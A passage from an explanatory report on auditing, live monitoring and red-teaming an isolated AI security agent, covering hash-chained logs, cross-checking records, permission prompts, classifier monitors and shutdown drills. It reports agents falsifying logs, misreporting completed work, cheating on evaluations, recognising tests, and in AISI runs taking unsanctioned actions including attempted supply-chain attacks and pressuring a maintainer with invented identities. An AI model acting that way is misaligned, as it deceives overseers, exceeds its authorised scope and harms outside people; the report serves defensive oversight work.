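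A witness also prevents the operator from showing different histories to different auditors. Each version would pass every internal check, but only one can match the root the witness holds. In the tests, outside anchoring was the only measure that revealed when auditors had been shown different histories.

The protection covers only entries made before the utility last sent a root to the witness. If the utility sends a root every hour, an intruder who takes over the log service can rewrite up to an hour of entries and write false ones from then on. The witness doesn't store the entries, so if the utility loses them, the root proves only that a log once existed.

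### An unaltered log can still omit an action

A hash chain protects the entries in a log but cannot reveal that an entry was never written. Zhao and colleagues prove this with two possible histories. In one, the agent makes two authorised requests and logs both. In the other, it also makes a third, unauthorised request and doesn't log it. Both histories produce the same log, with the same hashes and signatures, so an auditor cannot tell from the log alone which one happened.

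An auditor needs records from sources the agent does not write. For example, she could compare the loop program's log for one night with three other records: the tokens the authorisation server issued, the network connections the firewall recorded, and the disconnections the quarantine service carried out.

| Target | Loop program's log | Identity record | Network record | Tool record | What the auditor learns |
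|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workstation 14 | Request | Token | Connection | Disconnected | The records agree |
| Office computer 88 | Nothing | Token | Connection | Disconnected | The loop program's log omitted a request |
| Office computer 91 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Disconnected | Staff used the manual procedure, or someone found another route |
| Office computer 102 | Request | Token | Connection | Nothing | The request failed, or the service's log has a gap |
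| Unknown outside address | Nothing | Nothing | Connection | Nothing | The agent's server has a path that nobody declared |

The auditor has to compare the records in both directions. If she started only from the loop program's log, she would check workstation 14 and computer 102 and miss the other three rows. She also needs synchronised clocks and an account that only the agent uses. In a case that Zhao and colleagues constructed for teaching, a mail gateway shows four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's correctly signed log contains only three. A person may have used the same account, so nobody can tell who sent the fourth.

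Approvals need an independent record too. In the same case, a firm claims that a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's chat window recorded a user's confirmation, but the authorisation server had issued no permission. If the server's log is complete, that email refutes the claim. If the server had lost its log for that hour, the lack of a recorded permission would prove nothing. In such cases, Zhao and colleagues recommend giving a verdict of "undecidable" and reporting the lost log as a separate failure.

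Confirming a claim takes far more evidence than refuting it. The auditor must match every action in the period and have reason to believe that no action could avoid all the independent records. If a forgotten route bypasses both the gateway and the firewall, the records will all match but be incomplete. The search for such routes is therefore part of the evidence that the log is complete. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that hardware attestation of the gateway would help, but have not built it.

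### How well comparison works in practice

Dai and colleagues tested whether an outside record exposes false logs. They first added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and modified aider to falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs aider left out a reply from the model, and in 14 more it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because the entries were false when they were written and nobody changed them afterwards.

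The outside record, called a ledger, contained all traffic between the agent and the model, every process that started and every file that changed. Software compared it with the agent's log in both directions and exposed all 28 falsehoods.

Careful reading was much less effective at detecting altered logs. Dai and colleagues made small changes to 115 logs and asked three AI models to judge whether each log had been altered. One model flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered logs, but also 42% of the originals. Human readers, working in groups of three and deciding by majority vote, flagged 37% of altered logs and 10% of originals.

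In the most convincing test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before collecting any logs. The rules caught 64 of 66 alterations. They raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs, but flagged real omissions by SWE-agent in 15 of them. An earlier test shows why the rules should be fixed first. With exceptions chosen in advance, the comparison wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs. That fell to 1 only after the researchers added exceptions based partly on reading the logs. A utility that adopts this method should expect to make similar adjustments for its own software.

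An AI model was also given the rules and asked to add false entries that would pass. New text failed in all 65 attempts, but repeating a genuine sentence from the log worked in all 35. A stricter rule, under which each item in the ledger can match only one item in the log, stopped all 50 attempts in a second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered logs from another coding agent.

A false log is harder to detect when the agent's software also gives the model the same false information. The researchers changed failing test results to passing ones before either the model or the log received them, so the recorded traffic was also false. The record of processes still held the test program's failure code, which revealed the change in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide. The equivalent for the utility is a quarantine service that reports success without disconnecting anything. The gateway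 and the agent would both record a success, and only the network equipment would show that the workstation was still connected.

An auditor can also check the ledger against copies of model calls kept by the company that hosts the model. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched the ledger exactly. An operator who wants this evidence should check how long the provider keeps its copies.

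The study covers five coding agents on tasks of at most seven minutes, so it doesn't show how the comparison performs over a whole shift in a control room. The ledger also missed some changes to a run's final tool output, because the agent never sends that output back to the model.

### What an accurate record leaves unexplained

An attack can look like routine work even in a complete and unaltered log. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. Every log entry shows a trusted agent using its own permissions, which delays detection.

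This is why the entry for workstation 14 lists the agent's input sources. If the reviewer suspects a prompt injection, she can check the alert the agent read for instructions. The list shows which inputs could have influenced the agent, but not which one did.

An auditor cannot establish what happened by running the agent again, because its actions vary between runs and the model may have changed since. She can replay the model's recorded replies through the loop program and the gateway, but this checks only that the software would turn the same text into the same actions. If the original model is still available, she can also run it many times on the recorded input, with and without the suspicious text. If it requested quarantine in 18 of 20 runs with an email subject included and in 2 of 20 without it, that would be good evidence that the subject influenced the decision, though not proof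 of what happened in the original run.

Many models also produce written reasoning before they act, but this is output from the same model, so an auditor cannot assume it explains the action. It may leave out something that influenced the action, and a model following an attacker's instructions may give a plausible reason for doing so. An outside record of the reasoning proves that the model produced it, but not that it is true.

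Advice differs on whether to keep a record of an agent's reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude reasoning from their log because it varies between models and versions, it may contain private or proprietary material, and a provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. The Australian guidance recommends monitoring reasoning and flagging cases where an agent's behaviour differs from its stated intentions. The two positions are compatible if the auditor uses reasoning only as a lead. For example, if the agent wrote that workstation 14 was running a known malicious program, the auditor can look for that program in the recorded query result and use that result as the evidence.

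### Cost, volume and privacy

The cryptography adds little delay. *AuditWeave* (2026) reports that hash-chained recording took 93 times as long as adding items to a plain list, which sounds prohibitive. In absolute terms it still handled about 44,600 events a second on one processor core, or roughly 22 microseconds each. Other recent measurements are similar, apart from one that includes much more than logging:

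| Source | What the figure covers | Median or mean time | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Husain | Adding one signed, chained entry | 24 microseconds | Simulation on one laptop |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Recording one event with chain, Merkle tree and anchoring | 48 microseconds | Mostly artificial workloads on one computer |
| Nian and colleagues | Intercepting a tool call, checking it against policy and signing the record | 8.3 milliseconds | 1,000 consecutive calls |

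Even the largest figure is small compared with the time a model call takes, which is usually at least a second. In the second system, closing each batch of 100 events took about 30 milliseconds, and an operator can run this step in the background. None of these tests measured a busy production network, where storing events and sending them to the log service would probably take longer than hashing them.

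The amount of storage needed depends on what the utility logs. Bindschaedler and colleagues needed 512 bytes per event. If the agent handles 300 alerts a day with 20 events each, the log grows by about 3 megabytes a day. The text that the model reads takes more space, because the loop program resends the whole history with every call. If an alert takes 20 calls and each adds 1,000 words, logging every full input stores 210,000 words, while logging only the additions stores 20,000. Logging only the additions loses nothing as long as the log service also keeps a hash of each full input, so that an auditor can check her reconstruction.

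That text may also contain employees' names, login times and sometimes passwords, so the audit log itself can become a target. Nguyen and Husain store a hash of each tool's arguments instead of the arguments. This hides long texts well, but short values can be guessed. If an argument is the name of one of 200 computers on the network, anyone could hash all 200 names and see which one matches. Mixing a secret random value into each hash prevents this, but the utility must then keep both that value and the original argument for the auditor.

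Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the content of each event under its own key and put only its hash in the chain. An auditor investigating three events receives three keys and cannot read the others. The scheme depends on careful handling of the keys, since the key for a batch decrypts every event in it.

Encryption also makes deletion possible. The system in *aiAuthZ* clears the encrypted content of old entries but keeps their hashes, so the chain still verifies. An auditor can then confirm that the agent made a request and that the policy engine allowed it, but can no longer read what the agent had been told. Some intrusions are discovered only months later, so the utility should keep the content for as long as discovery might take, within legal limits.

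## Can defenders watch an isolated agent while it works?

An audit record shows what happened, but it can't stop an agent that is causing harm. The utility has also claimed that its duty analyst sees every tool call within five seconds and can suspend the agent within a minute. That requires live monitoring, which strong isolation can obstruct.

### The virtual machine that hid its agent

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on staff computers. It reports which programs run and which files they open, and security staff can use it to stop a program remotely. When companies evaluated Claude Cowork, their security teams asked Anthropic why their EDR couldn't monitor activity inside it. The virtual machine that confined the agent also kept out the EDR software, which could detect only the hypervisor process and not what ran inside the virtual machine.

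In May 2026, Anthropic's remedy was to let administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which it acknowledged was "not the same as live monitoring". Administrators may therefore learn of an action too late to stop it. The logs also contain only what the product's developers chose to record. An entry may show only that the agent ran a script, whereas EDR would have listed every program the script started.

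The product has since changed. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes a real-time stream of events, including tool calls and approval decisions, that customers can send to their own security tools. This removes much of the delay, but other limits remain:

- Administrators have to set up the stream, and sessions already running keep their old settings.
- By default, current versions leave out prompts and tool inputs, so an analyst may see that a command ran for 40 seconds but not what the command was.
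- A tool's result appears only when the tool finishes.
- The program that sends the events normally runs on the user's own device, according to Anthropic's event reference, so someone who controls the device could probably stop it.

Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announces that enterprise customers can get full session transcripts. Staff have to request them, so they are more useful for investigations than for live monitoring.

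An older case suggests that isolation and visibility can coexist. Falco, an open-source security monitor, normally watches the system calls that reach the host's kernel. It could not monitor gVisor sandboxes, because gVisor intercepts those calls first. InfoQ (2022) reported that engineers from Google and the security company Sysdig solved this by having the gVisor component that handles each call also send Falco a message about it. Falco then depends on the sandbox for its information, so an attacker who took over that component could send false reports.

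### Where to put a monitor

The utility could monitor its agent from four places.

| Position | What it sees | What it misses | Could the agent interfere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the sandbox | Programs, files and commands | Tools that run elsewhere | Yes, if its code gains administrator rights there |
| Tool proxy, such as the gateway | Each call, its details and any refusal | What a script does after it starts, and calls that bypass the proxy | Not directly, but it can make a harmful call look routine |
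| Network | Destinations, times and data volumes | Local activity, and the content of encrypted traffic unless a proxy decrypts it | Not directly, but it can hide data in permitted traffic |
| Host | System calls from a process or ordinary container | Most activity inside a virtual machine, and the reason for an action | Only by gaining control of the host's kernel or the monitor |

A monitor on the host can be more informative if it also records the model's traffic. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used eBPF, a way to run small checked programs inside the Linux kernel, to record an agent's system calls. It also captured the text exchanged with the model by reading it unencrypted from the agent's encryption library. It linked the system calls to this text by timing, by which program started which, and by matching details such as file names.

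In one test, a hidden instruction on a web page led a coding agent to send the computer's list of user accounts to an outside server. The monitor reduced 521 events to 37, from which a second AI model concluded that the agent's actions did not fit its task. Monitoring slowed three coding tasks by an average of 2.9%. The result shows that the method can work, but only against one attack. A program that carried its own encryption code could evade the part of the monitor that reads text.

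Harm can also pass through a file. Suppose a script in the utility's sandbox writes a file, and an unrelated clean-up program reads it an hour later and acts on its contents. A monitor that follows only the script and the programs it starts would miss the connection. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) marks the agent's process, every file it writes and every process that later reads one of those files. In a controlled test, this recovered a chain of events that was missing from the application's own trace, and it added 0.2% to 3.5% to the running time. A mark indicates possible influence but doesn't prove that data moved, so marks could spread to much of the system through a widely read file. The method also assumes that the agent has not gained control of the kernel.

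The Australian Signals Directorate recommends several independent monitors that check the agent's reports and the system logs against each other. An agent's reports can be wrong. In 11 of 36 steps in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), for example, OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI reported a task complete and its own tests passed, but it failed most of the hidden tests.

The gateway is the best place for the utility to start monitoring because every tool call should pass through it. The scripts also need a monitor that can observe activity inside their sandbox, and a network monitor would still work if someone took over the sandbox. The analyst should receive all three streams on one screen, linked by request number where possible.

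### What approval rates show

Another form of live oversight is to hold an action until a person approves it. Claude Code users approved 93% of requests, but that rate doesn't measure how many dangerous requests they let through. If 95% of the requests were harmless, perfectly careful users would have approved 95% of them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

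The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less at stake than an engineer in a control room. Anthropic was also arguing for its automated alternative. Even so, the study measured missed dangers directly, and the decline over a session is what approval fatigue would produce.

By August 2026, users were approving 97% of permission prompts but rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude presented. This suggests that people may scrutinize a few substantial decisions more closely than a long series of small ones. But the difference between the rates isn't a direct measure of attention, because a plan gives people more to disagree with, including matters of taste.

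Permission prompts fell by 84% after Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, because commands that stay within the sandbox's limits no longer need approval. The figure doesn't measure safety or show that people read the remaining prompts more carefully. Nobody reviews the commands that now run without a prompt, so the sandbox has to contain any harmful ones.

Users can also turn off the permission prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. An auditor who is told that "a person approves every action" should count how many actions were sent to a person for approval.

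At the utility, only quarantine requests need approval, so there should be few enough for the shift engineer to read each one. The approval screen should show the evidence for the request and what the workstation does, because a name and an "approve" button alone give the engineer little basis for a decision.

### Letting a model review the actions

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow or block an action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two stages. A fast filter flags suspicious actions, and the model then reasons about them and clears most of them. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output. The agent therefore can't argue for an action, and text planted in a file or web page doesn't reach the classifier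 directly.

Anthropic reports that auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but exceeds what the user authorised. That figure is based on only 52 real cases. If they were a random sample, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 91%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user.

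The miss rate depends heavily on the test:

| Test | Sample | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions from real sessions (Anthropic) | 52 actions | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data out (Anthropic) | 1,000 attempts | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands from the study of testers (Anthropic) | 1,053 commands | 11% |
| Tasks with unclear limits (Ji and colleagues) | 253 actions, not all of them harmful | 81% of those it should have blocked |

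The last result comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate*, in which Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately left the permitted scope or risk of each task unclear. They attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to this workload and do not claim that the two results conflict. Part of the problem was that auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without review, and 36.8% of the actions in their test took that route. When the expected command was unavailable, agents often got the same effect by editing a file. Even among the actions it reviewed, the classifier missed 70.3% of those it should have blocked.

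A command that looks harmless can also mislead a reviewer. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who asked for a deployment with a particular tool. Auto mode allowed it, and the tool also overwrote the project's source code. The paper proposes running the command in a sandbox first and giving the approver a short report of what changed. The median report was 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the raw record, and approval took about three seconds with or without the report. This works for files and databases that a sandbox can copy, but the utility can't use it to rehearse disconnecting a live workstation.

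Anthropic made auto mode the default for several plans in August, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice clearly applies to changes made in a control room.

### A day of 50,000 actions

A classifier that judges most actions correctly can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's agents take 50,000 actions in a day, of which five are harmful. The classifier catches 83% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless ones, the rate Anthropic measured on 10,000 internal tool calls.

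| | Total | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 5 | About 4 | About 1 |
| Harmless actions | 49,995 | About 200 | About 49,795 |

Only about 4 of the 204 alarms (2%) are real. An analyst who spends three minutes on each would need about ten hours to review them all. Reviewing so many false alarms could cause the same fatigue as permission prompts. For half the alarms to be real, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 12,000 harmless actions.

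If the classifier catches each harmful action independently, at least one of the five will go ahead on about 61% of such days. The chance that it catches all five is 0.83^5, or about 39%.

When Claude Code blocks an action, it returns the action to the agent, which usually looks for another way to do the task. A person only has to step in after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This avoids most of the human workload and means a false alarm causes little disruption, but it also gives a compromised agent more attempts to get past the blocks.

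The company could instead have the classifier review only the actions that can change something. Suppose 500 of the 50,000 actions can, and all five harmful ones are among them. With the same error rates, the classifier would raise about four true alarms and two false ones. Fixed rules at the gateway would have to control the other 49,500 actions, including any that read confidential data.

### Testing the monitors and the people

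A supervisor schedules unannounced drills to test the utility's monitoring claim. Each harmless test event carries a unique marker so that staff can later tell tests from real incidents. The detection rules must not look for the marker, or the drill will test only whether they can find it.

| Test event | Who or what should catch it |
|---|---|
| A script starts an unfamiliar but harmless program | The sandbox monitor |
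| The agent's credential requests a forbidden query | The gateway |
| A script looks up a made-up internet address | The network monitor |
| The agent's identity requests quarantine for a healthy spare workstation | The two approvers, who should refuse |

After the internal exercise in which an employee unknowingly gave Claude Code a malicious task, Anthropic staff shared the working prompt on Slack, the company's messaging service. Someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack, so staff added a marker called a canary string, distinctive text that would reveal whether an agent had picked up the message.

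Testers should measure detection and response separately. Suppose a test action happens at 02:40:00 and appears on the analyst's screen four seconds later. She suspends the agent at 02:40:45, and the gateway accepts the agent's last call at 02:40:52. Detection took four seconds, but at one call per second the agent could have made 52 more calls before the suspension took effect. (A later section covers a delayed response at OpenAI.) The utility should report its slowest results as well as its typical ones, and include results from night shifts. Even after 20 successful drills in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

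A monitor that has failed can look the same as one with nothing to report, so a tester should disconnect each one and check whether an alarm follows. Gaps in event numbers can reveal lost events, but Cowork restarts the numbering when a session resumes, so a simple check for gaps would be unreliable. The tester should also disconnect any automated reviewer. Cowork denies a call if its classifier can't return a decision. That is the safer default for most actions, but an urgent quarantine would then have to go through the utility's manual procedure.

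A shutdown rehearsal needs more than the suspend button:

1. The analyst suspends the agent at the gateway, so that no tool accepts new calls.
2. She ends the sandbox and everything running in it. The test should include a script that starts a background program and then exits, because Cui and colleagues warn that such programs can outlive the process that launched them.
3. Staff stop the loop program and check that nothing restarts it automatically.
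4. An administrator revokes the agent's credential and tokens. Testers repeat the revocation test from the gateway checks and watch the network monitor for further traffic.
5. Staff save the logs and case notes before anyone restarts the agent.

The agent and the analyst must have separate credentials, because revoking a shared one would lock the analyst out during an incident. In Cowork, revoking a session's token leaves the user's own token valid.

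The rehearsal should also include a quarantine request that both people have approved but the service has not yet carried out. The utility has to decide in advance whether suspending the agent cancels the request. Finally, the shift should handle alerts without the agent for an hour or two, because staff who can't manage without it will hesitate to turn it off.

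## What do red-team tests show about an agent's isolation?

Drills cover only the events that the utility's own staff thought of, and an attacker will think of others. A red-team test is an authorised attempt to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. If the team finds even one working path to the payroll server, the isolation claim is false. If every attack fails, Anderson's warning about tiger teams applies, and the value of the result depends on what the team tried and how.

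### Planning a test

Suppose the utility hires specialists to attack its alert agent. The two sides would first agree on a written plan:

| Part of the plan | The utility's version |
|---|---|
| Claim | No text in an alert can make the agent query a computer outside its list, or get a control-room workstation disconnected without both approvals |
| Threat model (who attacks, and what they can do) | An outsider who can get text into alerts through emails and file names, but has no account on the network |
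| Authorised scope | A copy of the agent, its gateway and three spare computers; nothing outside the utility's network |
| Permissions | The same tools, credential limits and approval rules as the live agent |
| Attackers | Two specialists who have the design documents, see the result of each attempt and can revise their attacks for two weeks |
| Repetition | 20 runs of each attack that works at least once, and of the ten most promising that don't |
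| Retest | The original attacks, new variants of them and a set of ordinary alerts, after every repair |

The test supports conclusions only about the attacks in its threat model. It would show nothing about an analyst who misuses the agent, which needs a separate test. The test copy of the agent needs realistic permissions because a weaker credential could make every attack look harmless. Real attackers rarely have the design documents, but they may have months to work. Giving the red team the documents partly makes up for its shorter time.

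Testers should judge success from the logs of the gateway and the quarantine service, not from the agent's own account. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that every model it had checked for cheating in evaluations tried to cheat. The models did not reliably admit this when asked.

A fix may block only the exact wording of the attack that prompted it. The red team should therefore withhold some working variants of the attack from the engineers until the retest. The tests include ordinary alerts because an agent that refuses everything would pass every attack test.

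### Testing the model and testing the boundary

Tests of the model's resistance check whether an attacker's text can make the agent attempt something harmful, while boundary tests assume this has already happened and check what the agent can then reach. For a boundary test, testers can send harmful requests with a script, as in the gateway checks, or tell a capable model to break out of a copy of the agent's environment. The script is easier to repeat, but the model may find routes the script doesn't cover. If the model finds none, that is weaker evidence, because another attempt might succeed.

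In the internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, Claude Code sent credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. The repetitions are enough to conclude that this one prompt probably works at least 82% of the time. They don't measure how often employees would fall for such a request, since Anthropic describes only one employee. A boundary test would have shown that the connection was open without involving an employee or a model, by running a script on the same computer that tried to send a dummy credential to an outside address.

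Boundary faults also seem to be common. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* lists the four faults that the company's red team usually saw in exploitable agents over six months: no control over who could use the agent, tools that ran arbitrary code, no limits on outgoing connections, and secrets that the agent could read in plain text. A tester can check for all four without tricking the model. Agents that ignored unauthorised users were much harder to test.

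Running the two kinds of test separately can miss attacks that combine software flaws with prompt injection. In July 2025, a team from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, worked with OpenAI to test ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on the user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team found two software flaws but at first thought that attackers couldn't use them because of other protections in the product. Testers who looked only at the software might have dismissed both flaws at that point. The team then combined them with a prompt injection and got past the protections about half the time. An attacker could have used this method to control the computer systems the agent could access in that session and to impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

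### Old attacks and new ones

The choice of attacks can greatly change a test's result even when the agent stays the same. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from January 2025, showed this with an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model now long out of date. "Agent hijacking" is CAISI's term for prompt injection through data that the agent reads. The tests used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks. In each scenario, the agent had a legitimate task and came across text with instructions to do something harmful.

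The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and AISI then used some of the office tasks to develop new attacks for the model being tested, and tried them on other office tasks they had set aside. The strongest of these succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the target system.

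CAISI also looked separately at five attack tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but rates varied widely between tasks. Data theft had a low rate, yet one success would do far more damage than many unwanted emails. The utility should report results for each kind of harm, because an average could hide a rare attack on the control room.

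Later evidence comes from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports at least one successful attack on every model. Success rates differed sharply between models, and the more capable models were not consistently more resistant. Attacks that worked on a resistant model were particularly likely to work on less resistant ones, but the reverse was not true. Testers and attackers can therefore both save effort by starting with attacks that worked on a more resistant model.

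In Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on one attempt and 5 to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. These rates are far lower than those from 2025, although the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. The 100-attempt rate is more relevant to an operator whose agent reads text from strangers all day.

### What a clean test proves

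Suppose the red team makes 300 attempts to break the agent's isolation and none succeeds. If 1% of such attempts would succeed on average, 300 straight failures would happen only about 5% of the time, because 0.99^300 is 0.049. Testers can therefore rule out success rates above about 1% at the 95% confidence level. After n attempts with no successes, the upper bound p solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives roughly 3/n.

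A bound of 1% sounds reassuring for one use of the agent, but not for many:

| Clean trials in a row | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in 100 uses, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

The utility's agent handles about 110,000 alerts a year. To claim with 95% confidence that the chance of one or more failures in a year is below 5%, the utility would need about 6.4 million trials with no failures. Nobody will run that many tests on a language model for one utility. This is a strong reason to put the important limits in the gateway, where a script can test all 2,400 combinations of query and computer.

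The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and that the test inputs resemble those the agent will receive in use. An attacker who adapts breaks both assumptions, because each attempt depends on the results of earlier ones and the attacker looks for unusual inputs.

Suppose one in 10,000 possible email subject lines always misleads the agent. A test of 300 random subject lines would have a 97% chance of including none of these, and the agent would meet one about once a month in ordinary traffic. But an attacker could practise on another copy of the same model until they found one, then succeed against the utility on the first attempt. A clean test would accurately show that random subject lines rarely mislead the agent, but it would not measure how well the agent resists an attacker who can search for one that works.

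Dependence between attempts can also make the total risk lower than the simple calculation suggests. If each attack on Opus 4.7 had an independent 0.1% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 9.5% of the time, which is more than the 5 to 6% measured. Rounding could explain that gap, since a rate of 0.055% rounds to 0.1% but would give about 5%. Rounding can't explain CAISI's 2025 result, in which 25 attempts raised the average success rate from 57% to only 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, there would be a less than one in a billion chance of 25 failures in a row. Some cases must have been much harder to attack than others. A tester therefore can't calculate the risk over 100 attempts from the risk of one, and should measure both.

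### When the agent goes beyond its scope unprompted

An agent can also fail without an attacker. AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, describes a routine evaluation in which this happened. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on simulated networks, where each agent had to solve a security challenge. The agents worked inside virtual machines. AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

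| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

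The five other models had about nine runs each. Nine clean runs are consistent with a failure rate as high as 28%, so the zeros are weak evidence about those models. The runs also affected one another, so the overall figure of 10 in 122 is not a stable rate. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used what it left behind.

The agents used a connection that AISI had left open, and did not break out of their virtual machines or attack AISI's own systems. The study therefore shows what an agent might do with a permitted path. The instructions probably contributed to their behaviour. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but did not cover how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the task look impossible by legitimate means. AISI doesn't think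 this fully explains the behaviour, because some agents acted this way even when they had what they needed.

The main lesson for planning a red-team test is that the written scope needs a firewall to enforce it. AISI's general security monitoring detected the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. The institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced in October that most work could resume, after the institute had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reviewed the design of its tests.

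In September, AISI published a study of the same kind of behaviour, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026). Other AI models simulated the response to every tool call, so the agents could not reach real systems. Each agent had a difficult security challenge with a stated scope. Earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. The researchers again switched off the cyber classifiers, which they think would have blocked much of what followed.

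GPT-6 Astra reached the last stage, trying to deliver malicious code to an outside software project, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 was tested on only some of the scenarios. Some runs ended before the agent got past an earlier stage, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

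Souly and colleagues then added one sentence to the instructions, stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. In the ten scenarios that had provoked the most misbehaviour in early testing, unsanctioned actions fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Clear instructions evidently help a great deal, but agents can still act outside them. If the 49 runs were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 19%. The uncertainty is larger than that because the runs repeated only ten scenarios.

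In the same ten scenarios with the original instructions, Astra asked for permission for a specific action in 82% of runs. The automated reply always told it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs Astra treated this as approval. A red team should therefore give the utility's agent a vague reply, or none, when it asks to quarantine a workstation. The gateway should still block the quarantine, because it accepts only recorded approvals of that exact request.

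### Narrow scenarios

By contrast, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In OpenAI's own simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour.

The two results are compatible because they come from very different tasks. OpenAI simulated its own staff's coding work, while AISI wrote scenarios likely to provoke a particular failure. Neither test resembles handling a night of security alerts at a utility. A buyer who saw only one result could easily choose the wrong model. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the independent findings, although the system card describes them.

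Because the scenario was built to provoke bad behaviour, the 29.2% figure is not a forecast for normal use. The test is meant to find conditions under which the agent fails, and an attacker or a badly configured task could create those conditions in practice. The utility needs to replay last month's alerts to estimate how often the agent oversteps in ordinary work, and to run deliberately difficult cases to see how it fails.

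AISI based its simulation on recent incidents, which makes the scenarios realistic but ties them to failures people have already seen. The institute calls finding new kinds of failure an urgent and open technical question. Giving the red team some unscripted time partly addresses this. Boundary tests also help because the gateway's refusal doesn't depend on anyone having predicted why the agent would make the request.

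### Agents that recognise a test

The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation to get a good result. Hiding the test from them is difficult. In April 2026, AISI described placing an open-source agent in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent worked out the institute's name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed part of the institute's research history.

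An agent that suspects it is being tested may behave well for that reason, which makes the system look safer than it is, or it may see no harm in an attack because it thinks nothing is real. Astra often reasoned about whether parts of AISI's simulation were real and correctly spotted some errors in it. Souly and colleagues believe that this awareness may have driven some of the attacks, in which case 29.2% would overstate the rate on a real network. They still find the behaviour concerning. The July incident supports their concern because its targets were real, although AISI can't say when those agents understood that.

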